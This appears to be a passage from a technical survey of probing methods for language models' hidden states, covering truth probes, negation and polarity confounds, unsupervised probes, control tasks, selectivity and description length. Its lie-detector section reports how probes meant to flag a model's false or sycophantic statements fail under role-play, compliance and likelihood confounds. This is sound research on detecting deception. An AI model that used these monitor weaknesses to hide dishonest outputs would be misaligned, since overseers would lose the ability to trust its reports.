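The best-known confound of truth involves negation and is much simpler than plausibility. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's truth probes and tested them on negated statements. The original datasets contain true and false statements on subjects such as animals, chemical elements and companies, nearly all of them affirmative. Azaria and Mitchell had tested each probe on a subject left out of its training data, to check that it worked beyond the subjects it was trained on.

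On the model LLaMA 30B, the rebuilt probes passed this test. They correctly classified 81% to 83% of scientific facts and 72% to 77% of statements about companies, depending on the layer. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 37% to 41% for scientific facts and 43% to 56% for statements about companies.

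A probe could produce this pattern by detecting whether the subject and the rest of the sentence belong together. "The earth" and "orbit the sun" go together with or without "not", so the probe would label both versions true. A probe that was right on 82% of affirmative statements would be right on 18% of negated ones if "not" had no effect on its output. The observed accuracies are higher than that, so the negation seems to have affected the probes' outputs to some extent.

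More varied training data helped only a little. Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, and the probes then classified 53% to 60% of the negated scientific facts correctly. When they swapped the two negated sets, training on the facts and testing on the companies, the probes classified 57% to 63% correctly.

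They also argue that negation is only one of many properties that can match truth in such data. Researchers need statements with undisputed labels, so the true ones are usually also widely believed, easy to verify online and acceptable to say. A probe could detect any of these properties instead of truth. Better data can separate some of them from truth, but separating all of them would require contested statements, whose correct labels researchers don't know.

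### Probes trained without labels

Training without labels seemed to offer a way around this problem. Burns and colleagues had proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". If x⁺ is the version ending in "Yes", x⁻ the version ending in "No", and p the probe's output, training minimizes

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

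The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second pushes one of them toward zero, which keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Before training, the method rescales the hidden states of the "Yes" and "No" versions separately, to remove information about which answer each one contains.

Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS on pairs of affirmative and negated statements. The probes met the training objective almost perfectly, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, which shows that the probe was detecting negation despite the rescaling.

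*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that the objective can't single out truth. Take any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it mentions cats, and let h be 1 if the question has it and 0 otherwise. Set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is zero. A probe that detects mentions of cats therefore satisfies the objective as well as one that detects truth. The proof shows that such solutions exist, but which one training finds depends on which features stand out in the hidden states.

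"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" describes experiments that made features other than truth stand out. One experiment used film reviews, where contrast-consistent search (CCS) normally detects whether the review is positive, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. On the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

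A more realistic version inserted the sentence "Alice thinks it is positive" or its opposite, again at random. CCS and two other unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. In another experiment, on classifying texts by topic, the prompt described Alice's general attitude in the same words every time, without her opinion on the particular text. Almost half of the CCS probes still learned Alice's opinion on the texts about companies. A plot of the hidden states for the film reviews showed that they reflected both the review's opinion and Alice's, but the method had no criterion for selecting the review's.

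These results concern probes trained without labels. Training with labels would not push a probe toward Alice's opinion if her opinions were assigned at random. The results still matter for probes trained with labels, because they show that a model's hidden states can represent someone else's belief prominently enough for a probe to pick it up instead of the answer.

### Separating polarity from truth

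In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation for the failures on negated statements. They found that two directions separate true from false statements. One, t_G, has the same meaning for all statements. The other, t_P, depends on polarity, meaning whether the statement is affirmative or negated. In simplified form, the hidden state of a statement is

h ≈ m + τ t_G + τπ t_P

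where m is an average, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and π is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one.

This model predicts when a probe will fail. Among affirmative statements, going from false to true changes the hidden state by 2(t_G + t_P), so a probe built from the class means points along t_G + t_P. Among negated statements, the same step changes the hidden state by 2(t_G − t_P). The probe's score then changes by

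2(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe still scores true negated statements higher than false ones. If t_P is longer, the probe scores the false ones higher, and testing it only on affirmative statements would not reveal this.

Bürger and colleagues used both kinds of statement to build a classifier that estimates the general direction separately. According to a summary of *Truth is Universal*, the classifier was correct on 94% of simple statements. In more realistic scenarios where the model itself lied or told the truth, it was correct in 95% of cases, compared with 79% for logistic regression. In a discussion of the work, one of its authors accepted that the general direction could be a combination of other features, because the tests couldn't cover every possible change in the data.

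In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that the balance between the two directions changes with depth. They trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and applied them to negated versions. The probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements by layer 4, but their AUROC on negated statements was close to zero from layer 4 to layer 10 and became high only in the middle layers.

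The lengths of the two directions fit this pattern. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in the hidden states, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analyzed, each accounted for about 33%. From layer 16 on, the general direction accounted for more. A researcher who studied layer 7 using only affirmative statements would therefore report a nearly perfect truth probe, even though it gets negated statements backwards.

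Poulis and colleagues also tested statements whose truth the model has to work out. A probe trained on statements that exactly two of two listed cities are in a country scored only 0.57 when the list had five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. With two cities, the model can check that both are in the country without counting. Probes trained on arithmetic with one operation also did much worse on equations with two or three. These failures suggest that probes trained on easy facts may not detect a general property of correctness. However, the harder statements were also longer, and Poulis and colleagues couldn't rule out that length affected transfer.

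Their experiments with prompts help assess the possibility of a shared "yes". When they put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the original ones. Without the final "Answer", the directions stayed close to the originals, so the change may reflect the model preparing a reply. Such prompts also improved the transfer of probes from arithmetic to facts. For arithmetic with two operations, transfer was weak without an instruction, but AUROC averaged 0.96 with one. A common representation of correctness could explain this, but so could the model preparing to write the same kind of answer in both tasks.

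### Role-play and lie detection

A model may state a falsehood because it is playing a character who believes it. Developers want lie detectors to flag such statements because they still give the user false information. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says in its default role as an assistant.

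The dataset contains 8,916 responses from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered 1,486 questions truthfully as an assistant and falsely as one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. In this form, the system prompt (the instructions that set up the model's role) is enough to predict whether an answer is labelled true or false, because every false answer follows a character prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt.

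To remove this cue, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the same character prompt. A probe then has to separate, for example, "the Moon landing was real" from "the government faked it" when both appear to come from a conspiracy theorist. This reverses two other correlations, because the false answer is now usually more likely and is also the one that follows the prompt.

To test these properties individually, they built three more datasets in which truth and a suspected confound always point in opposite directions.

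- **Likelihood:** The model sees a quiz in which wrong answers earn points and most earlier answers are wrong. The next wrong answer is then more likely than the right one.
- **Character's belief:** The prompt says that a character called Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but that the reply may agree or disagree. The correct answer contradicts Nora's belief.
- **Compliance:** The prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)" and the incorrect one as "[11]".

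The table shows AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for a new probe and seven of the nine existing probes in the results. The two omitted probes each come from a single pair of "yes" and "no" answers.

| Probe's training data | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
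| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Stories with a reason to be honest or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
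| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the existing probes look like good lie detectors with separate prompts, but two of those in the table fall below chance when the character prompt is the same. The probes are most consistently weak on compliance, where all seven score below 0.5 and most score below 0.2. They rank the wrong answer in the right brackets above the correct answer in the wrong brackets.

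Showing the model text that it would not have written does not by itself explain the drop under the character prompt. As a control, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, and the "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.991, compared with 0.328 after the character prompt. Under the assistant prompt, likelihood and compliance favor the true answer, so a probe that relies on them does well.

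The new probe differs mainly in its training data, which add questions with an instruction to answer wrongly to the simple affirmative and negated facts used for earlier probes. For example, one prompt contains an instruction to always answer "No", followed by a question about whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both answers, with "Yes" labeled honest and "No" labeled deceptive. In these examples the wrong answer follows the instruction and is also far more likely, so the probe can't learn to treat compliance or likelihood as truth.

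Adding these questions but no new topics raised the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000 and the score under the shared character prompt from 0.885 to 0.975. Reading the token that marks the end of the reply, instead of the last token of the statement, had already raised the score with separate prompts from 0.628 to 0.900.

The new probe's AUROC, averaged over the characters, was at least 0.900 on all three models, whether the prompts were separate or shared. No existing probe did this. The new probe was much weaker in some cases, however. On Gemma 3, its AUROC for the Harry Potter wizard was only 0.693 under the shared prompt, perhaps because models' training data includes so much about that fictional world.

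As in the digit example, a probe can have a perfect AUROC on these tests and still respond to the confound. Suppose a probe's score is T + kC, where T is 1 for a true answer, C is 1 for a compliant one, and k is the weight on compliance. In the compliance test, C is always 1 − T, so the score equals k + (1 − k)T. The AUROC is 1 whenever k is below 1, even if k is 0.9, and 0 whenever k is above 1.

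Passing the three tests doesn't guarantee that a probe will work elsewhere either. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three but only 0.171 under the shared character prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounds probably remain. Their role-play tests used single exchanges, but models can drift into a character over a long conversation.

### A flaw in the data or a fact about the model

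If changing only the training data produces a probe that works when the two properties don't match, the original problem was mainly in the data. This happened with compliance. The hidden states of Llama 3.3 70B already contained a direction that separated truth from compliance, but probes could fit the earlier training sets without finding it.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on one kind of truth generally transferred to others, but failed on some kinds of lying, including sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. Training probes on all the kinds together restored strong performance. They also found that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, moved the representation of sycophantic lying further from those of other kinds of truth.

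Polarity can likewise involve both a flaw in the data and a fact about the model. The flaw is a training set without negated statements, which hides the strong dependence on polarity at layer 7 of Llama 3.1 8B. The dependence itself is a fact about the model. Training data balanced between affirmative and negated statements would force a probe to use the general truth direction, which is weak at that layer, so the researcher might have to look at a later one.

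A probe's failure on balanced data is harder to interpret. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes still did poorly on negated statements after training on some of them. LLaMA 30B might not have represented truth consistently, or the probes might have done better with a different layer or more examples. Levinstein and Herrmann examined only layers near the end of the model, and only a few hundred of the training examples contained negations.

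A probe can't show whether a model's confusion of validity with plausibility affects its judgments, but the model's answers can. Qwen2.5 32B rejected 39% of the valid arguments with false conclusions when it answered directly, so the confusion isn't only an artifact of probing. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that it comes from such models' training text, in which valid arguments usually also have true premises.

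Whether such a property counts as a confound also depends on the probe's purpose. Plausibility is a confound for a probe of logical validity, but a probe meant to predict which arguments the model will call valid has to detect plausibility as well. When a model plays a flat-earther, a probe that follows the character's beliefs is a poor detector of falsehood, although it might track the character accurately. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to base labels on the facts or on the model's answers or role before they can say which correlations to remove from the data.

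## Control tasks and selectivity

A common check on a probe's score is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and compare the two scores. Hewitt and Liang introduced this check in 2019 in response to probes that memorize, and the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues puts it first in a list of standards for probing studies. Random labels reveal a different problem, a cue in the data, only if the researcher randomizes them in a way that keeps the cue's link with the label.

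### Random labels for words

The main example was part-of-speech tagging. For each word in a sentence, a probe reads the word's hidden state and predicts one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. Because the same words occur again and again, a flexible probe could learn a separate answer for each word without finding anything grammatical in the hidden state. To measure how well a probe can do this, Hewitt and Liang built a control task:

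1. List every distinct word in the data.
2. Draw a random tag for each word, with each tag as likely as it is in the real data.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
4. Train the same kind of probe on these labels and test it on new sentences.
5. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the selectivity.

In the control task, "dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so the probe has to identify each word and memorize its tag. Its highest expected score is the share of test words that occurred in training, plus the share of the rest it would get right by chance.

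The table shows results on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that take the rest of the sentence into account. The neural networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with one hidden layer.

| ELMo layer | Probe | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| First | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| First | MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
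| Second | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real tags. It also learned most of the random tags, so that small lead may come from its flexibility. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered its accuracy and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, the most popular way of constraining probes at the time, did not reliably help.

The linear probe is more selective on the second layer, although earlier studies had found higher tagging accuracy on the first, which suggested that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that probes there use it as a shortcut to predict the tag.

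This explanation involves a surface cue, the word's identity, which anyone can recognize without understanding the sentence. But the control score shows only that this cue is easier to read from the first layer, not that the probe trained on real tags relied on it.

Selectivity can also be negative. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports this for two properties of a sentence's grammatical structure, the length of the links between words and the depth of a word in the tree they form. These properties depend heavily on context, while a linear probe can easily identify the word itself, so the random labels were easier to learn than the real ones. A negative value therefore means that the real task was harder than the control task, not that the hidden states lack grammatical information.

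### A probe that reads only length

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 answerable and 1,000 unanswerable questions, and 90% of the answerable ones are long, compared with 10% of the unanswerable ones. Suppose also that the hidden state encodes the length of each question but not whether it has an answer. A probe trained on the real labels learns to classify long questions as answerable and short ones as unanswerable, and it is right 90% of the time.

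For the control, the researcher shuffles the labels across all 2,000 questions. About half of the long questions and about half of the short ones now have the label "answerable". Length no longer predicts the label, so the probe scores about 50%.

selectivity = 90% − 50% = 40 points

This is higher than any selectivity in the ELMo table, although answerability plays no part in it. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to length as well as to answerability, so the drop to 50% shows only that the real labels are related to something in the hidden state.

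The length example is a counterexample to Barez and colleagues' claim that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the target property. Low selectivity is more informative, because if a probe learns random labels nearly as well as real ones, much of its score on the real labels could come from memorization.

The original control for words has the same weakness. A probe that used only the endings of words would do fairly well on the real tags, because many words ending in "-ly" are adverbs. It would do badly on the random tags, which are unrelated to endings. Its selectivity would therefore be high even though it had found only a spelling pattern.

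### Labels for whole sentences

Hewitt and Liang's control task doesn't work as intended for answerability, truth and validity, which are properties of whole texts. The task depends on words recurring. "Dog" has the same random tag in the training and test sentences, so a probe that memorizes the tag in training can predict it correctly in the test sentences. Whole sentences rarely recur, so if each has its own random label, the training labels contain no information about the test labels, and even a probe that memorizes every training example will score at chance on the test set.

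Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, used a control task for parts of speech but considered the method inapplicable to sentence-level tasks. For news topic classification, they instead compared their probes with probes on an untrained network. This baseline can help detect surface cues because an untrained network still passes on information about which words are in the text. A high score would therefore suggest that the words alone are enough to predict the topic. A low score would be harder to interpret, because averaging over an untrained network's outputs can obscure a cue.

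Other studies still use random labels for whole inputs. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes on 13 models to sort inputs into three classes by the evidence they contain. Accuracy was 0.69 to 0.91 with the real labels and averaged 0.332 with shuffled labels. The paper takes the difference as evidence that the probes depend on meaningful labels instead of separating arbitrary classes.

The shuffled score was close to one third for every model, and was 0.328 for both a 90-million-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter one. Chance accuracy with three classes is one third, so this result was predictable without training a probe. Subtracting the shuffled score from the probe's score gives only the margin over chance, and a probe that read only the length of the evidence would also pass this test.

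*Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigned a random letter from A to D to each question in a benchmark about images. For probes at one position in the model, selectivity exceeded 25 points in all five versions tested, and the paper concludes that the result is not an artifact of the type of probe. But because the letters were assigned question by question, a much more flexible probe would probably also have scored about 25% on them.

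A probe can beat chance by much more than it beats a classifier that sees only the text. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.2 3B to tell which of ten emotions a short description expresses. The best probe on held-out descriptions was right 63.6% of the time, which is 53.6 points above chance but 9 points above a TF-IDF classifier, which used only the words and was right 54.6% of the time. Vocabulary can be a strong clue in this task. For example, one description labelled "grateful" contains the word "thankful".

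*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports comparisons with shuffled labels and with a classifier given only the text. The shuffled-label scores stayed near chance, but they would have done so whether or not the text contained a cue.

Shuffling sentence labels can catch statistical mistakes. With 100 test questions, half in each class, a probe that guesses will often score between 40% and 60%, and repeated shuffles show how wide this range is. If a researcher tries 30 layers and reports the best test score, repeating the entire search on shuffled labels shows how much of that score could come from picking the best of 30.

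A sentence-level control can measure memorization only if some feature, such as a template, a topic or a named person, appears in both the training and test data. The researcher could give each template one random label. A probe that recognized templates would then score above chance on new sentences, just as a probe that recognizes words does in the original control task.

Another option is to train and test the probe on different words, as *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) does in its study of how models count letters. The paper argues that this removes the concern behind control tasks, that a probe may simply memorize words, because a memorized list doesn't help with new ones. This is correct for memorization, but the probe could still use a cue that both sets of words share. For example, if longer words tend to contain more of the letter being counted, the probe could estimate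 the count from word length.

### Shuffling within levels of a cue

A researcher can make random labels reflect a suspected cue by grouping examples that share the same value of the cue and shuffling labels only within each group. The method comes from statistics, and *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning* (2018) applied it to machine learning, with age and sex as examples of confounds. *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019) illustrates it with sex. Shuffling the women's labels among the women and the men's among the men preserves the association between sex and the label exactly, but breaks any link between the label and the data that doesn't run through sex.

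In the length example, the researcher would shuffle labels among the 1,000 long questions and separately among the 1,000 short ones. After the shuffle, 90% of long questions are still labeled "answerable". The probe that uses only length therefore also scores 90% on the control, so its selectivity is zero.

The table compares this probe with two others that read answerability perfectly, one of which can also read length.

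| What the probe can read | Real labels | Shuffled freely | Selectivity | Shuffled within length | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 90% | 50% | 40 | 90% | 0 |
| Answerability only | 100% | 50% | 50 | 82% | 18 |
| Both | 100% | 50% | 50 | 90% | 10 |

The probe in that row reaches 82% even though it uses no information about length. An answerable question is long 90% of the time, and its shuffled label is then "answerable" with probability 0.9. The other 10% of the time it is short, and that probability is 0.1. The shuffled label therefore matches the true one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

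*Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (2019) objects to the method because, when the cue and the label are associated, shuffled labels still match the true ones more often than chance, so a classifier can score well on them without using the cue. This complicates the proposal in *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) to measure how much confounding a classifier has learned by averaging its score over many such shuffles. In the example, a probe with no access to length would appear to have learned a good deal about it.

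Even a perfect detector of answerability has a selectivity of only 10 or 18 points here, because length already predicts most labels. So when a cue is strong, low selectivity is only weak evidence that the probe hasn't learned the concept. If every long question were answerable and every short one unanswerable, the shuffle would leave every label unchanged, and selectivity would be zero whatever the probe had learned. The same would happen if each class came from a different source and the researcher shuffled labels within sources.

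A clearly positive value shows that the probe can detect something relevant besides the cue, but the probe may still rely partly on the cue. For example, Klein's mixed score depends partly on numerals but still ranks every problem correctly, so it would pass this test whenever numerals alone predict the label imperfectly.

The method also accounts only for the cues the researcher thought to include. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) included several at once when probing for categories of word meaning, by shuffling labels among tokens that were similar in frequency, length, the size of their vectors, spacing and type of character. With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which occurs when the score on the real labels beats every score on shuffled labels.

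Adding cues soon makes the groups very small. Five cues with three levels each produce 243 groups, so 1,000 questions would leave about four in each. Where a group has only one question, or all its questions have the same label, shuffling changes nothing. The control then retains some real labels, and selectivity comes out too low. Wider groups avoid this problem but let the cue vary within each group. If "long" covers everything from 25 to 80 words, and answerability still rises with length in that range, a probe that detects only length can score higher on the real labels than on the control labels.

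Sometimes a shuffle preserves a cue without any grouping. *Refit the Probe* (2026) probed for labels that change from token to token and moved each sequence's entire series of labels to another sequence, which kept the mixture of labels at every position the same. On a task with nested brackets, predicting labels from position alone gave an accuracy of 0.242. The control probes averaged between 0.2415 and 0.2432, while the real probes reached 1.000, so position cannot explain the result.

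### Position in a chain of thought

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used both a control in the style of Hewitt and Liang and a shuffle within levels of a cue. They had two models reason in writing through questions from 25 tasks. They then inserted hidden states from the reasoning, one at a time, into a run in which the model answered the same question directly. They labelled a state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" otherwise. For each task, they trained a linear probe to distinguish the two kinds of state and tested it on unseen questions.

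Earlier states in the reasoning are more often recovering than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested this with two sets of control labels.

The origin control assigns the same random label to all states at a given position, while preserving the overall proportion of recovering states. Position takes the place of the word in the original control task. Because the same positions occur in every question, a probe can learn the random labels from some questions and apply them to others.

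The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. Each position keeps its true share of states labeled as recovering, but the questions those states come from are random. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the 25 tasks.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Selectivity against the origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
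| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against the within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The origin control shows that the probes can decode position to some extent. The within-position control shows that relying on position alone would, on average, do only slightly better than guessing on the real task. Position therefore can't explain most of the probes' scores.

Individual probes varied around these averages. On multistep arithmetic, LLaMA's probe had an AUROC of 0.879 and a within-position selectivity of 0.180, so the control probe reached about 0.70. Position could therefore account for roughly half of the LLaMA probe's margin over chance. On questions about causes, Qwen's probe reached only 0.524, but its selectivity was still positive, at 0.042, because the control probe happened to score below 0.5. Mehrafarin and Konstas note that within-position selectivity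 was positive for all 50 probes, but a positive difference means little when the real score is near chance.

Question difficulty remains a possible confound. Questions differ in how many recovering states they have, and for LLaMA, 350 of the 9,120 questions had none. A probe that recognizes easy questions might therefore do well on the real labels. It could also beat the control, because the within-position shuffle breaks the link between a label and its question. Shuffling labels among the states of each question would test for this cue directly, because it would preserve each question's share of recovering states.

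### Whether probe capacity matters

A control task is supposed to measure the probe, not the model. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case where this assumption failed. They trained a series of artificial token vectors that, when placed before the text, made GPT-2 itself produce the label, instead of training a classifier on GPT-2's hidden states. They compared this prompting probe with ordinary probes on GPT-2 and on a copy with randomly reset weights.

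| Accuracy (%) | GPT-2, real tags | GPT-2, random tags | Reset copy, real tags | Reset copy, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

On the trained model, the prompting probe has the lowest selectivity of the three, 19.80 points, and so appears to memorize the most. On the reset copy it learns almost nothing, which suggests instead that it memorizes little. Resetting the model would not change the control score if that score depended only on the probe, so Li and colleagues conclude that it also depends on the representation. The result makes selectivity harder to interpret but doesn't provide a new way to detect surface cues.

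Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the goal of selectivity itself. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a label T and a hidden state R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state is known. A trained probe gives an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty, and a better probe gives a tighter limit. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe available, however complex, and there is no difference between extracting information and learning the task.

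They also question whether memorization should count against a probe, since knowing a language includes memorizing words. They point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag a word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favors probes that are bad at memorizing.

One disputed case involves a surface cue. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their MLP probe often labelled singular names ending in "-s", such as "Systems" in a company's name, as plural. They suspected the MLP was flexible enough to combine the ending with other signs that the word was a name. The linear probe made this mistake less often. Pimentel and colleagues reply that a more accurate probe misreads the representation less often overall, so they recommend using a better probe. Neither argument shows whether a given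 probe depends on the ending.

Pimentel and colleagues prove that if different sentences always produce different hidden states, a sentence's hidden states together contain exactly as much information about any label as the sentence itself. This is awkward for the information view, because a perfect probe would then reveal facts about language and nothing about the model. They conclude that researchers should study how easily information can be extracted, but they don't propose a way to measure this.

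Mutual information counts a surface cue like any other information. In the length example, the uncertainty about each label is 1 bit. Once the length is known, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits

so a hidden state that contains only length has 0.531 bits of information about answerability.

A second proposal in the same paper is more useful here. A control function c keeps only part of what is in the hidden state, and the gain is the information that this part leaves out:

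gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

In the experiments, the control function c kept a word's identity and discarded its context. For part-of-speech tagging, BERT showed a gain over standard word vectors in only five of eleven languages, and the gain never exceeded 9% of the initial uncertainty about the tag. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true gain and reflects the difficulty of estimating it from limited data. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that the error in such a comparison is small when the probes fit both tasks about equally well.

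If c keeps only length, the gain is zero for a hidden state that contains only length and 0.469 bits for one that determines answerability. Like a shuffle within levels, the gain helps control for a cue that the researcher has named. Conditional probing is a later, practical comparison based on this idea.

Much of the argument about capacity doesn't apply to directions computed by subtracting class means. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) makes this point about directions taken from one set of prompts and applied unchanged to another, where no probe is trained on the data used for scoring. Surface cues can still affect these directions. For example, if the prompts in one class are longer on average and the hidden state encodes length, the difference between the means will include length.

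### Minimum description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort a probe needs as well as its accuracy. In their setup, Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the hidden states predict the labels well, she can send a short message, but the number of bits must also account for the probe that makes the predictions.

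One method, the online code, avoids sending the probe. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels without using the hidden states. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block and use the predictions to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. With K classes and S blocks, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their hidden states)

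where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1 and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. The code is short if the probe learns to predict accurately from few examples.

The other method, the variational code, counts the cost of the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(y | h)]

Here α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is the distribution that training produces. KL(β ‖ α) measures how far β departs from α, and is the code length for the weights. The second term is the code length for the labels, averaged over weights drawn from β.

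This measure deals well with the problem that control tasks were meant to solve. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, an MLP was less accurate on the real tags (93.7%) than on the random ones (96.3%). But the random tags took much more effort to learn, with an online code of 302 kilobits compared with 173 for the real tags. Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but the code was always shorter for the real tags.

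Layers can rank differently depending on whether researchers subtract a probe's accuracy on random tags or measure the effort of learning the real ones. In Voita and Titov's experiments, ELMo's first layer had the shorter code for the real tags, 96 kilobits compared with 115 for the second. But selectivity, calculated from their accuracies, again favors the second layer, 7.9 points to 5.6, so these results do not settle which layer is better.

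Description length does not control for surface cues and can even favor them. Voita and Titov write that any regularity linking the hidden states to the labels can shorten the code, and a simple cue is often the easiest regularity to learn.

Suppose that 1,000 labels from the length example would take 1,000 bits without the hidden states. If the hidden states contain only length and a probe learns the rule from the first 10 examples, the remaining labels take 0.469 bits each, for a total of about 474 bits. Suppose that other hidden states determine answerability perfectly, but in a form that the probe learns only after 500 examples. The first 500 labels then take 500 bits and the rest take almost none, so the total is about 500 bits and the hidden states that contain only length have the shorter code.

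Comparing the code for the real labels with a code for labels shuffled among examples of the same length would correct for this, because length would shorten both codes. As with accuracy, the protection against the cue comes from the choice of control labels.

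## Text-only baselines and the removal of suspected cues

Control labels measure what a probe can learn without the target concept. Researchers can also measure how well the text alone, without the hidden states, predicts the label. If a classifier that only counts words matches the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the language model contributes anything. When researchers suspect a particular cue, such as length, they can try to remove it from the data or the hidden states and see how much of the score remains.

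### Building the baseline

A text-only baseline should differ from the probe only in its input. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which probes for unsafe requests, uses logistic regression and the same splits for both, with hidden states as input to the probe and text features as input to the baseline. The paper tries four sets of text features: single words, single words plus pairs of adjacent words, sequences of three to five characters, and the number of characters. It compares the probe with the best baseline, which uses the character sequences. Trying several sets reduces the chance that a poor choice of features will hide a cue.

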